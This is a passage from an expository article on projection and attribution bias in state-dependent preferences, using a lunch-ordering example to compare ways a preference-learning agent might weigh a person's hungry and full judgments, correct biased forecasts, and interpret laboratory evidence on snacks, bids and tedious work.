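However, the customer's present state may distort their memory of how much they valued things in the other state. Suppose they remember each value from the other state as halfway between its true value and its value in their present state. When full, they remember the burger's value when hungry as 6 instead of 9, and report that hunger adds 3 points. When hungry, they remember its value when full as 6 instead of 3, and again report a gain of 3, though the true gain is 6. Asking in both states would not reveal the error, because the two reports agree. Attribution bias can add a further error.

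Approval after the event has a similar weakness. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may approve of having been steered into a life-changing decision only because the decision changed their values. A hungry customer who is delighted with a burger is also judging it by the values of one state.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two people who must either agree on an outcome or accept a known fallback. They choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. If the two bargainers are the customer when cold and the customer when hot, and the fallback is worth zero to both, the rice bowl has the highest product, 7 × 6 = 42, compared with 27 for the burger and 20 for the salad. No lottery between the dishes gives a higher product.

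The rule needs no common unit, because multiplying all the hot values by four multiplies every product by four.

| Rule | Scores for X, Y, Z | Scores with hot values multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 sum | **8.4**, 6.8, 4.2 | 9.6, **10.4**, 9.6 |
| Equal weights | 6, **6.5**, 6 | 9, 15.5, **19.5** |
| Nash product | 20, **42**, 27 | 80, **168**, 108 |

Designers can also account for the share of time spent in each state by raising the cold value to the power 0.8 and the hot value to the power 0.2 before multiplying. The salad then wins with 7.2, against 6.8 for the rice bowl and 3.7 for the burger. But it needs a cold share of about 75% to win, compared with 57% under the weighted sum, because a very low value in one state reduces a product more than a sum.

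The Nash product needs no common unit, so it ignores real differences in intensity, such as hunger making lunch matter four times as much. The result also depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a dish worth 6 when the customer is cold and 0 when the customer is hot, the salad wins because its gains of 4 and 2 have a larger product than the rice bowl's gains of 1 and 6. The burger drops out because it is worth less than the fallback when the customer is cold. If the fallback is instead worth 0 when cold and 5 when hot, the burger wins. Two people who fail to agree usually have a real fallback, such as walking away from a sale, but for two states of one person the designers may have to invent one.

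Pettigrew's argument for averaging is also an argument against multiplying. He argues that a compromise should not be further from everyone's values than it needs to be. The square roots of the Nash products, which rank the dishes in the same order, are about 4.5, 6.5 and 5.2. In straight-line distance, these scores are 6.0 from the customer's cold values and 4.6 from the hot ones. A weighted average with 43% of the weight on the cold state is closer to both, at 5.7 and 4.3. Pettigrew proves that for any other kind of compromise, some weighted average is closer to everyone's values. However, he measures distance on a common scale, so his proof doesn't help designers who chose the Nash product because they had no such scale.

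### Ranking only what every state agrees on

Bernheim and Rangel use neither weights nor intensities. Their criterion ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any of the conditions that count. If the person has consistent preferences within each condition and could face any menu in any of them, this means the person must prefer x to y in every condition.

The criterion doesn't rank any of the three lunches above another, because the customer's preference within each pair reverses between the cold and hot states. For example, they prefer the salad to the rice bowl when cold and the rice bowl to the salad when hot. All three dishes therefore count as acceptable choices, including the rice bowl, which the customer would never pick from the full menu in either state. It is acceptable because they prefer it to the salad when hot and to the third dish when cold.

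The criterion can still rule options out. If the restaurant offered to choose between the salad and the burger each day by tossing a coin, the toss would be worth 6.5 when cold and 5.5 when hot. The rice bowl is worth more than the toss in both states.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings cannot be circular. Suppose a person never chose y when x was available, never chose z when y was available, and never chose x when z was available. They could not choose any of the three if offered them all, which contradicts the assumption that they choose something from every menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person makes.

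But the criterion gives no ranking in the cases where a designer needs help, and each condition added to the list can only remove rankings. "Never" is also a very strict requirement. A customer who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks every dish occasionally, so a learner that applied the criterion literally to their record would eventually rank nothing. To avoid this, the learner would have to ignore rare choices, and its designers would have to decide how rare a choice must be before it is ignored.

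Bernheim and Rangel would rather leave out conditions in which a person misunderstands the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know which way the traffic comes from, so nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that cues associated with an addictive drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, and that choices made away from those cues are a better guide. For the lunch customer, leaving out the hot state would rank the salad first, and leaving out the cold state would rank the burger first. Leaving out a state gives it a weight of zero, so excluding one requires strong evidence that the person was mistaken and did not simply want something different.

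It is also unclear whether hunger belongs on the list. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger at the time of eating as part of the outcome, so the person chooses a plan for what to eat at each level of hunger. Their criterion then applies when a person's hunger while ordering changes which plan they pick. Applying it to the table of lunches means reading the two columns as two judgments of the same standing order, rather than as how much the person enjoys that order on two kinds of day.

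### Learning from people who don't change their minds

If one customer's choices conflict, other customers' choices may help. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study decisions that depend on a frame, meaning a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not what they prefer. They assume that people who would choose the same option under every frame prefer that option.

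Their method can learn about this group even when each person chooses only once. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If customers are randomly assigned to the two policies, and making an option the default never makes anyone switch away from it, then the 40% who opted in would also have shared their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opted out would also have refused under the opt-in policy. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or 53%, of them prefer to share their data.

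The same calculation would work if 40% of full customers and 65% of hungry ones ordered a burger for next Tuesday, since hunger today doesn't affect what Tuesday's burger will be worth. It would not work for lunches eaten straight away. Goldin and Reck similarly argue that the season isn't a frame when people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, because it changes what they prefer.

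The designers most need to interpret the choices of the remaining 25%, who may differ from the rest. Perhaps many customers order salads consistently because they rarely get very hungry. In pension records, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer enrolling. Without further assumptions, their method shows only that between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share their data. If the default pushes some people the opposite way, the range widens to 5% to 100%.

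To learn about the inconsistent group, Goldin and Reck suggest using something, such as time pressure, that changes how susceptible people are to the frame but not what they prefer. Many visceral states would not meet this condition. Fatigue, for example, may make people more likely to accept a default, but it also changes what they want.

For every pair of dishes, the customer with the standing order prefers a different one in each state, so they belong to the inconsistent group. For this customer, the method gives only an estimate based on other people.

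### Letting the person set the weights

The customer may also have views about how much each state should count. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives such views a role in his research agenda for combining one person's preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) covers this agenda. Armstrong's proposal weights preferences by their strength and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, then raise or lower the weights of the ordinary ones. A faint wish of this kind need not overrule a strong ordinary preference.

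Suppose the agent starts with equal weights, and the customer, when full, wants their hungry wishes to count half as much as their full ones. The full state then gets a weight of two thirds and the hungry state one third, so the salad scores highest, at 7.3. But if the customer, when hungry, thinks their full self is joyless and wants those wishes to count half as much instead, the weights are reversed and the burger scores highest, at 7. Armstrong's agenda combines the preferences a person has at or around one moment, so here the result depends on whether the customer is hungry or full at that moment.

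Pettigrew objects to any rule that defers to higher-order preferences, because they often change together with the ordinary ones, and appealing to a third level to settle the matter may lead to a fourth. He also questions why higher-order preferences should have priority. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes they enjoyed Handel could become consistent by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish. This second objection applies less to Armstrong's proposal, because there a higher-order preference only adjusts the weights.

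Bernheim and Rangel raise a related difficulty with asking people which of their own choices should count. If a person chooses one thing in advance and another at the time, they must also decide in advance which choice should count. They make that decision at the same distance from the experience as the first choice, so it can't settle whether distance improves judgment.

Higher-order preferences can also make the agent count the same concern twice. *Combining individual preference utility functions* points out that when a system adds up different people's preferences, many of them are about how other people live. Similarly, a person's preferences in one state can be about what they do in another. Suppose the customer, when full, gives the burger only a 3, partly because they disapprove of eating burgers when hungry. If the agent also reduces the weight of the hot state, it counts that disapproval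 again.

These difficulties matter less when a person's higher-order preferences stay the same while their ordinary ones change. The former heroin user whom Loewenstein describes may be an example. If he would have wanted the craving to be given little weight both during it and afterwards, the agent would not have to decide which state to ask him in. Self-binding rules depend on the same kind of agreement, and a person can sometimes endorse the same rule in two states even when they judge every option differently in each.

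## Formal models of projection and misattribution

The rules for weighing states assume the agent knows what each dish is worth to the customer when hungry and when full. But a customer who orders dinner straight after lunch gives the agent only a forecast of what dinner will be worth. To infer the true value from the forecast, the agent needs a model of how such forecasts go wrong.

### The projection model

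Loewenstein and colleagues treat a forecast as a weighted average of two true values:

predicted value = (1 − α) × u(c,s) + α × u(c,s′)

Here c is the outcome, s is the outcome state and s′ is the judgment state. u(c,s) is what the outcome will be worth when it arrives, and u(c,s′) is what it would be worth if it arrived now. When α is between 0 and 1, people get the direction of the change right but underestimate its size. The full customer knows that a burger will appeal more at seven o'clock but underestimates how much more.

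Loewenstein and colleagues find this pattern in nearly all the evidence they know of on how people mispredict their tastes. The possible exception is noise. People expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated, so they predict the wrong direction of change, and no α between 0 and 1 can describe their forecasts.

The formula also covers outcomes that arrive in several states. Suppose a customer with α = 1/2 considers a standing order for 20 burgers and will be hungry on half of the days. With Schilbach's values of $5 per burger when hungry and $1 when full, the order is worth $60, but the customer will value it at $80 when hungry and $40 when full. In the analysis of durable goods by Loewenstein and colleagues, the error equals α times the number of days times the gap between today's value and the average one, so it grows with the length of the commitment.

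### Working back to the true value

Rearranging the formula gives the correction that a learner would apply:

u(c,s) = [prediction − α × u(c,s′)] / (1 − α)

For Schilbach's full customer, who has an α of 3/4 and predicts $2, the correction gives (2 − 0.75 × 1)/0.25 = $5.

Dividing by 1 − α also magnifies any slip in the answer. If this customer had carelessly said $2.50, the corrected value would be $7, so a 50-cent slip would become a $2 error. Slips double when α is 0.5 and grow tenfold when it is 0.9. Averaging repeated answers helps if the slips are random, but the number of answers needed rises with the square of the magnification. The learner needs 4 times as many answers as with unbiased forecasts when α is 0.5, 16 times as many at 0.75 and 100 times as many at 0.9. At α = 1 the forecast contains no information about this evening, so no number of answers would be enough.

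The learner may also have the wrong α. Suppose the true α is 0.5, so the full customer predicts that a burger will be worth $3 to them when it will be worth $5.

| α that the learner assumes | Corrected value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | $3.00 | −$2.00 |
| 0.25 | $3.67 | −$1.33 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | 0 |
| 2/3 | $7.00 | +$2.00 |
| 0.75 | $9.00 | +$4.00 |
| 0.9 | $21.00 | +$16.00 |

Correcting with an α that is too low removes only part of the error but never makes the estimate worse. Too high a value overcorrects, and above 2/3 the estimate is less accurate than the uncorrected answer. Designers who are unsure of α should therefore choose a low value.

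The correction also overshoots if the customer has already adjusted their answer for the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people are unaware of their error as they make it, though they mention that some shoppers know not to shop on an empty stomach. A customer who knows that they undervalue dinner after lunch might raise their answer to $5, and a learner that then applied α = 3/4 would estimate $17.

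### More than one kind of state

Loewenstein and colleagues use a single α for simplicity but warn that it is too restrictive as a general definition. A single α implies that a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine predicts the effects of thirst and of addiction equally badly. It also doesn't allow for a full person predicting hunger well while a hungry person predicts fullness badly.

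In an appendix to the working-paper version, Loewenstein and colleagues give each kind of state its own α, assuming that the states' effects add up. Assuming a single α instead can lead to large errors. Suppose a customer who is full and rested values a cook-it-yourself meal kit at $5. By evening, hunger will add $4 to its value and tiredness will subtract $4, so it will still be worth $5. If the customer's α is 1/4 for hunger and 3/4 for tiredness, they foresee a gain of $3 and a loss of only $1, and predict $7. With any single α they would predict $5, because the kit is worth $5 both now and in the evening. A learner that assumed a single α of 1/2 would adjust the $7 prediction to $9, further from the true value of $5.

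The effects of different states aren't always additive, since tiredness may dull the appetite. The broadest definition in the appendix drops the formula and requires, for each kind of state, only that forecasts lie between present and future tastes and that the error does not shrink as the present and future states move further apart. Even without knowing α, a learner can use this definition to bound the true future value and tell which way to adjust a forecast. If a burger is worth $1 to a full customer now and they predict it will be worth $2 this evening, its true value this evening is at least $2.

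### Projection inside a likelihood function

A learner that works from comparisons never sees forecasts in dollars, but it can put projection inside the Bradley-Terry model. Let d(s) be the gap between the scores of A and B in state s. The chance that the customer chooses A is then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(1 − α) × d(s) + α × d(s′)])

The likelihood of a record is the product of these probabilities over all the customer's choices, and the learner now fits α along with d(hot) and d(cold).

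Take the earlier customer who prefers A by 3 points when hot and B by 1 point when cold, and suppose that α is 1/4. The model predicts these gaps and choice rates:

| | Meal will arrive in a hot state | Meal will arrive in a cold state |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when hot | 3 points, A chosen 95% of the time | 0 points, 50% |
| Asked when cold | 2 points, 88% | −1 point, 27% |

The two matched cells, hot-hot and cold-cold, give the true gaps, which differ by 4 points. When the customer is cold, their forecast for a hot meal falls 1 point short of the true gap, so α is 1/4. When the customer is hot, their forecast for a cold meal is also off by 1 point out of 4, which gives the same α. If that second forecast had shown A ahead by 1 point, a choice rate of 73%, the error would have been 2 points out of 4, and the learner would need a larger α for forecasts made when hot.

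This calculation assumes that the customer answers equally consistently in all four cells. People may answer more erratically about meals they will eat in another state, which would pull the choice rates towards 50%, so either projection or erratic answering could explain the fall from 95% to 88%. To tell which, the agent can ask about a pair of dishes where the customer prefers the same one in both states, but more strongly in the present state. Projection would make them choose that dish more often than in a matched answer, while erratic answering would make them choose it less often.

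### When the last experience colours the rating

Attribution bias has a parallel formula, from a framework by Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*:

judged value = (1 − γ) × u(c,s) + γ × u(c,s_last)

Here s_last is the state in which the person last had the thing. A bibliographic record at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists the article by Haggag and colleagues as retracted, without giving a reason. The formula can still serve as a definition, but the listing is a reason for caution about the paper's experimental and field results. Some evidence for the bias comes from other data. For example, *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that US Military Academy students were about 10% less likely to major in a subject if their introductory class in it met at 7:30 in the morning.

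In *Recitation 10*, a set of slides for an MIT course, Olssen and Rafey (2020) work through an example about exercise. On a cool day, a run is worth 10 to a student called Maddie and a gym session is worth 7. On a hot day, the run is worth 5 and the gym session 6. Today is cool, so she should run. If it was hot the last time she did each, she judges the run at 10 − 5γ and the gym at 7 − γ, and she wrongly goes to the gym if γ is above 3/4. If her last run was on a cool day, she chooses the run for any value of γ. Today's weather and her true tastes are the same in both cases.

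A learner that records only the present state therefore can't remove the bias. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the learner asks full customers what a burger would be worth to them now. The true answer is $1. Customers who last ate one when full say $1, but those who last ate one when hungry say $3. The learner records both answers under "full". If 80% of the customers last ate the burger when hungry, the average is $2.60, and collecting more answers won't bring it down. Matched-state elicitation doesn't help either, because the judgment state and the outcome state already match. If the learner also records the earlier state, it can apply the same kind of correction as before, which gives (3 − 0.5 × 5)/0.5 = $1.

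A delivery agent could estimate a customer's earlier hunger from the time of the previous order. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong extend the theory to expectations. When a meal turns out better than expected, a person feels elated and may attribute the elation to the food. To correct for that, the agent would also need a record of what the customer expected.

Correcting one bias while ignoring the other can do harm. Take the customer who orders dinner after lunch from a restaurant last tried after a long hike, and suppose the meal is worth $1 to them when full, $5 in ordinary evening hunger and $9 after a hike. A simple way to combine the two models is to give the judgment state a weight of α and the last experience a weight of γ, and leave the rest for the true value. If α and γ are both 1/4, then

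forecast = 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = $5

The errors from projection and misattribution cancel exactly. A learner that corrected only for projection would raise the forecast to $6.33. An agent that instead asked at seven o'clock would get an answer of $6, which would still be too high because of the hike.

### What forecasts alone leave open

The corrections above assume that α is known, but a learner can't estimate it from forecasts made in only one state. If full customers value a burger now at $1 and predict they will value it at $2 this evening, the true evening value could be $2 with no bias, $3 with α = 1/2, or $5 with α = 3/4. More answers from full customers would only make the $1 and $2 estimates more precise.

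Forecasts in both directions don't settle the question either. Suppose the same customer, when hungry, predicts that a burger after a meal will be worth $4. This forecast and the $2 forecast made when full fit α = 3/4 and true values of $5 when hungry and $1 when full. They fit equally well if the customer has no bias and values a burger at $2 when hungry and $4 when full. Those values would be strange, but only common knowledge about hunger rules them out. A single matched answer can distinguish these cases. If the customer says $5 when hungry and about to eat, the two forecasts imply a value of $1 when full and an α of 3/4.

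Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge in their working paper that the model makes no predictions until someone specifies how true tastes change. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Probe*, raise the same problem with using it on sales records, where true future preferences may be unavailable. They study shoppers who want one video game and are offered a discounted bundle that includes it. Their own model gives each shopper a parameter for misjudging the chance of needing the extra items later, which they learn from past purchases. It balances precision and recall better than earlier methods when predicting what people buy. But the parameter may improve these predictions without measuring projection, because a shopper who keeps buying bundles may overestimate their future interest or may simply enjoy owning games.

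Sometimes a person's behaviour supplies the matched answer. Kaufmann's *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies the α model to fatigue, using the example of a student, Anna, whose α is 1/2. Each hour of study is worth 3 to her, and the unpleasantness of continuing equals the number of hours she has already worked. While fresh, she expects to tire only half as fast as she will, so she plans to study for 6 hours. After 2 hours she plans a total of 4, and she stops after 3, which is the best choice, because by then she is deciding about work in the state she is in. In this example, a fresh student plans to study for 3/(1 − α) hours, so an observer who knows that Anna planned 6 hours and stopped after 3 can work out that her α is 1/2. Anything else that makes students plan too much, such as wanting to sound diligent, would inflate the estimate.

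But what people do in the moment can also depend on a forecast. In another of Kaufmann's examples, Alice needs 6 hours to finish a college application that is worth 12 to her if finished and nothing otherwise. The unpleasantness of the work will total 18, but while fresh she predicts only 9, so she starts. An agent that treated her starting as a matched answer would wrongly conclude that the application was worth the effort.

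### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes well beyond projection. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, the procedure that turns those wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A customer who orders a burger whenever hungry may want burgers and choose well, want salads and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing in particular and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same orders, however long the customer is observed.

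Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve such a surplus of explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, accounts such as the fixed routine are among the simplest, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. An account with realistic wants and biases is longer, and reversing both its wants and its planner gives an account of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite. The learner therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's wants or planner that observation alone can't supply.

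According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even when a person makes no systematic errors, their behaviour determines their reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but that the ambiguity between values and errors may remain however many tasks the learner observes. The learner may also have no sign that its model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that such a learner still recovers a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the person's own. For example, an agent that assumed α = 0 would still produce a score for every dish.

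An agent that only has to repeat what the customer would have ordered can avoid the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng that, for a common class of reward functions, a system can learn to imitate an expert without identifying what the expert wants. But if projection bias leads the customer to order too little dinner after lunch, the agent will do the same.

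The argument for matched answers also rests on a normative assumption, that people judge correctly when they are in the outcome state. A designer who trusted only cold judgments could conclude from the same four choice rates that it is the hot customer who is wrong about hot meals, and nothing in the data would contradict this. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion about burgers, and Armstrong and Mindermann see this kind of agreement as a resource. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that designers could build in. They agree less about cravings and severe pain.

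### Building in known biases

In the mid-2010s, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman assumed they knew which kind of bias a person had and estimated its strength together with the person's preferences. They studied short-sighted planning and overweighting of immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann use this work to explain why treating errors as random noise can fail, since a person who keeps making the same mistake then appears to want the result. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how the person plans, either from tasks where the person's goals were already known or by assuming that people are close to rational. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a finding by Chan and colleagues (2021) that irrationality can make preferences easier to infer if the learner models it correctly. For projection, a meal for which the agent already has a matched answer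 is the equivalent of a task with known goals.

More recent work has looked for less demanding assumptions. One option is to keep the Bradley-Terry model and lower β, a parameter for how reliably people choose the option they value more. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to setting β for a whole scenario, because the learner then also discounts answers that avoided the bias. For example, an agent that lowered β for everything said after lunch would discount customers who forecast their hunger accurately. Lowering β also reduces an answer's weight relative to other evidence without changing which option it favours, so if projection has led a customer to pick the wrong dinner, the answer still counts in favour of that dinner.

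*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already behaves well and assumes only that their choices improve over time. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The assumption of improvement suits a newcomer to a city who is still finding good restaurants, but it suits hunger less well, because adults still project their hunger after a lifetime of meals, according to evidence Kaufmann cites.

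*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest recent counterpart to the identification problem for α. A user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes, which bias may distort. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose two restaurants serve a customer good meals on 80% and 40% of visits, but the customer notices only half of the good meals. Biechy and colleagues prove that this customer's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an accurate customer with the same initial beliefs whose restaurants serve good meals on 40% and 20% of visits. The observer can therefore do no better than chance at telling the two customers apart, however long it watches.

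An observer can detect some biases by intervening. A user with confirmation bias tends to dismiss bad results from an option they already trust. To test for this, the observer can force a run of failures on that option. An accurate user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues give a formula for a run length that is sufficient if the user starts out confident enough. The same test fails for the customer who overlooks good meals, because a forced bad meal looks the same to that customer as to an accurate one. Whether an observer can detect confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

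Few customers would tolerate an assistant that spoiled their meals to study their judgments, but to study projection, the agent can intervene just by changing when it asks. If it asks about the same seven o'clock dinner at 11:45 and again at 1:30, and the answers differ by more than the customer's usual inconsistency, at least one forecast is wrong. Asking again at seven gives the matched answer from which the agent can estimate α, provided that it also knows what the dinner would have been worth at 1:30 and that the customer last visited the restaurant in ordinary evening hunger.

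## Laboratory experiments that vary the state at choice and at consumption

An agent can test how hunger affects a customer's judgments by asking about the same dinner before lunch, after lunch and at seven o'clock. Psychologists and economists have run larger experiments of this kind, mostly with snacks and tedious work, and their results give a rough idea of how strong projection bias is. The results also show a problem with matching states, because people choose differently for next week than for right now even when they are equally hungry on both occasions.

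### Four groups of office workers

Early experiments usually compared only two groups. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) describes one in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had attempted it and become curious. The first group evidently underestimated their future curiosity. But the comparison can't show whether they foresaw most of it or none, because nobody chose for a time when they would not be curious.

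To measure the error as a share of the real change in tastes, an experimenter needs to cross the judgment state with the outcome state, which gives four groups. Read and van Leeuwen did this with 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack, to be delivered in a week, and asked which one they would like. Some people chose just after lunch, when most would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, a Dutch nut snack, Mars bars and Snickers bars. Each group had 50 people, and the table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

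| | Snack will arrive when hungry | Snack will arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing when full | 56% | 26% |

Within each row, only the outcome state changes. The differences are 36 and 30 percentage points, so people did take their future hunger into account. Within each column, only the judgment state changes, and the differences are 22 and 16 points. Present hunger can't affect how good a snack will taste next week, so these are forecasting errors.

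The matched cells, 78% and 26%, serve as the benchmark because a hungry person choosing for a time when they will also be hungry doesn't have to imagine another state. Both mismatched groups moved toward the benchmark for their future state but not far enough, as the projection model predicts. Loewenstein and colleagues say that the data fit the model exactly if the matched cells reflect true preferences.

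### From percentages to α

Under the projection formula, α is the forecasting error divided by the full difference between the two states. For the snacks, that gives

hungry people choosing for when they are full: α = (42 − 26) / (78 − 26) = 0.31

full people choosing for when they are hungry: α = (78 − 56) / (78 − 26) = 0.42

A learner using the Bradley-Terry model would work in log-odds instead of percentages. The two estimates would then be 0.31 and 0.44, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

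Both calculations assume that the four groups would have behaved alike in the same conditions, since each person was in only one group. They also use time of day as a measure of hunger, so the measured effect includes other differences between early and late afternoon, such as tiredness and the nearness of dinner. People also had to predict for themselves how hungry they would be. A full worker who picked an apple for 4:30 may have underestimated how good a Mars bar tastes to a hungry person, or may not have thought about being hungry by then. Loewenstein and colleagues note that this distinction makes little difference to their model. It matters to a designer, though, because a reminder might correct the second mistake but not the first.

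With 50 people in each cell, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.16, so the gap between 0.31 and 0.42 could easily be chance. Read and van Leeuwen found no statistical evidence that hungry and full people differ in how badly they forecast. Averaging the two estimates gives an α of about 0.37.

Uncertainty is another possible explanation, because people who are unsure may answer erratically, which also moves choices towards an even split. Both mismatched groups were closer to 50% than the matched group with the same state at consumption (42% compared with 26%, and 56% compared with 78%).

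### What people chose on the day

A week later, the experimenters returned at the promised time and offered everyone a free choice, without mentioning their first choice. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had originally picked, and the experimenters told them they could have any of the snacks. The shares for that day follow from the switching rates that Read and van Leeuwen report.

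| State at first choice, then at delivery | Unhealthy, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy, chosen on the day | Healthy choosers who switched | Unhealthy choosers who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, hungry | 78% | 92% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, hungry | 56% | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, full | 42% | 82% | 69% | 0% |
| Full, full | 26% | 70% | 62% | 8% |

The people in the last row were full both times, yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to 70%. Projection bias can't explain this, because their state didn't change. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the rise to the extra weight people give to immediate rewards. Suppose an apple brings 25 units of benefit when eaten and 200 later, while a chocolate bar brings 100 at each time. Suppose also that people give later benefits half the weight of immediate ones. For a snack to eat now, the apple scores 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate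 100 + 50 = 150. For a snack next week, every benefit is halved, so the apple scores 112.5 and the chocolate 100. A person with these values would order the apple and then swap it for the chocolate, without misjudging either snack.

This objection does not apply directly to the estimates of α, because all four groups made their first choice a week ahead, so the pull of immediate rewards should have affected none of them. But the matched cells then show what people want for a future hungry or full self, which may differ from what that self will want. If the benchmark were instead the choices made on the day, it would be about 90% unhealthy snacks for hungry people and 76% for full people. An α between 0 and 1 can only produce forecasts between those two figures, and the mismatched forecasts, 42% and 56%, are below both.

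Read and van Leeuwen compare people in the matched groups to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. The smokers feel the desire and so know how strong it is, but they demand more self-control of their future selves than of themselves now. On this reading, the advance choice of an apple is partly a plan and only partly a forecast, so an agent that "corrected" it to chocolate would override the plan.

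An early answer may also influence a later one. Among people who were full when they took their snack, 82% of those who had first chosen while hungry took an unhealthy one, compared with 70% of those who had first chosen while full. The difference could be due to chance, but Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people partly stuck to their first choice. If so, when an agent asks a customer about dinner at 1:30, it may slightly change the answer it gets at seven.

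### Bids for food

Fisher and Rangel (2013), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, had people bid money for foods, which shows both the size and the direction of their errors. They varied hunger both when people bid and when they ate. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run “Hot” and “Cold”*, they told bidders which items they would eat when hungry and which when full, so bidders did not have to guess their future state. Even so, hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack to eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for a snack to eat when hungry.

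Each error is a fraction, α, of the difference between a snack's value to a person when hungry and its value when full. Since the two errors are nearly equal, α must be nearly the same in both directions. Its size depends on how much hunger adds to the snack's value. An error of 20 cents means an α of 1/2 if hunger adds 40 cents, and 1/4 if it adds 80.

Fisher and Rangel traced the errors to how people evaluated taste and found no sign that judgments of healthiness caused them. They suggest helping people forecast basic qualities such as taste, rather than trying to change how people think about health. A lunch agent could try this by asking a full customer how good the burger will taste at seven o'clock before asking whether to order it. They didn't test in their experiment whether that question would reduce the error.

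### Tired workers

Fatigue is easier to control in an experiment than hunger because researchers can assign people a set amount of work. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when asked right after a bout of work than when asked before it. Augenblick and Rabin interpret this as projection bias, since being tired today doesn't make next week's transcription harder.

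People also chose 10–12% fewer tasks for immediate work than for any future date, a preference for the present like the one in the snack experiment. This difference is about as large as the effect of fatigue, so a learner that records tiredness but not whether the work starts now would leave out an equally important part of the context.

Kaufmann's work on effort is theoretical, but Kaufmann (2019) registered an online experiment in which people would sign up for future work both when rested and when tired. Everyone would do the same total amount of work, with some people doing the heavy session first and others the light one, to keep differences in experience from being mistaken for projection. The registration described the study as still in development.

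The most direct evidence against the rival explanation, uncertainty, comes from Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's *Failures in Forecasting* (2023). They asked workers how many extra rounds of a tedious task they would do for a bonus. Some workers had done only 5 rounds and were fairly fresh, while others had done 20 and were tired. Fresh workers were willing to do about 10.6 extra rounds per dollar, and tired workers about 6.8. A separate group of predictors did the same task and guessed the workers' answers, earning a bonus for guesses within 5 rounds.

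On average, predictors were accurate about workers in the same state as themselves. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by about 50%, but they had not yet been tired and may not have known how unpleasant the task would become. Tired predictors had less to be uncertain about because they had already been fresh, but they still underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21%.

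One group of predictors guessed about fresh workers twice, first while fresh themselves and then while tired. Their first guesses were about right. When tired, they lowered their guesses by 19% and became less accurate, which reduced their expected earnings. Projection explains this change, whereas uncertainty would not, because they had learned nothing new about fresh workers in the meantime and had gained experience of the task.

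Confident predictors did not forecast better. Those who at some point called themselves extremely confident later revised their guesses by 27% on average, compared with 15% for the rest. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch found this in an unplanned analysis, so it needs confirmation. Still, it gives a learner reason not to trust an answer more just because the customer sounds sure.

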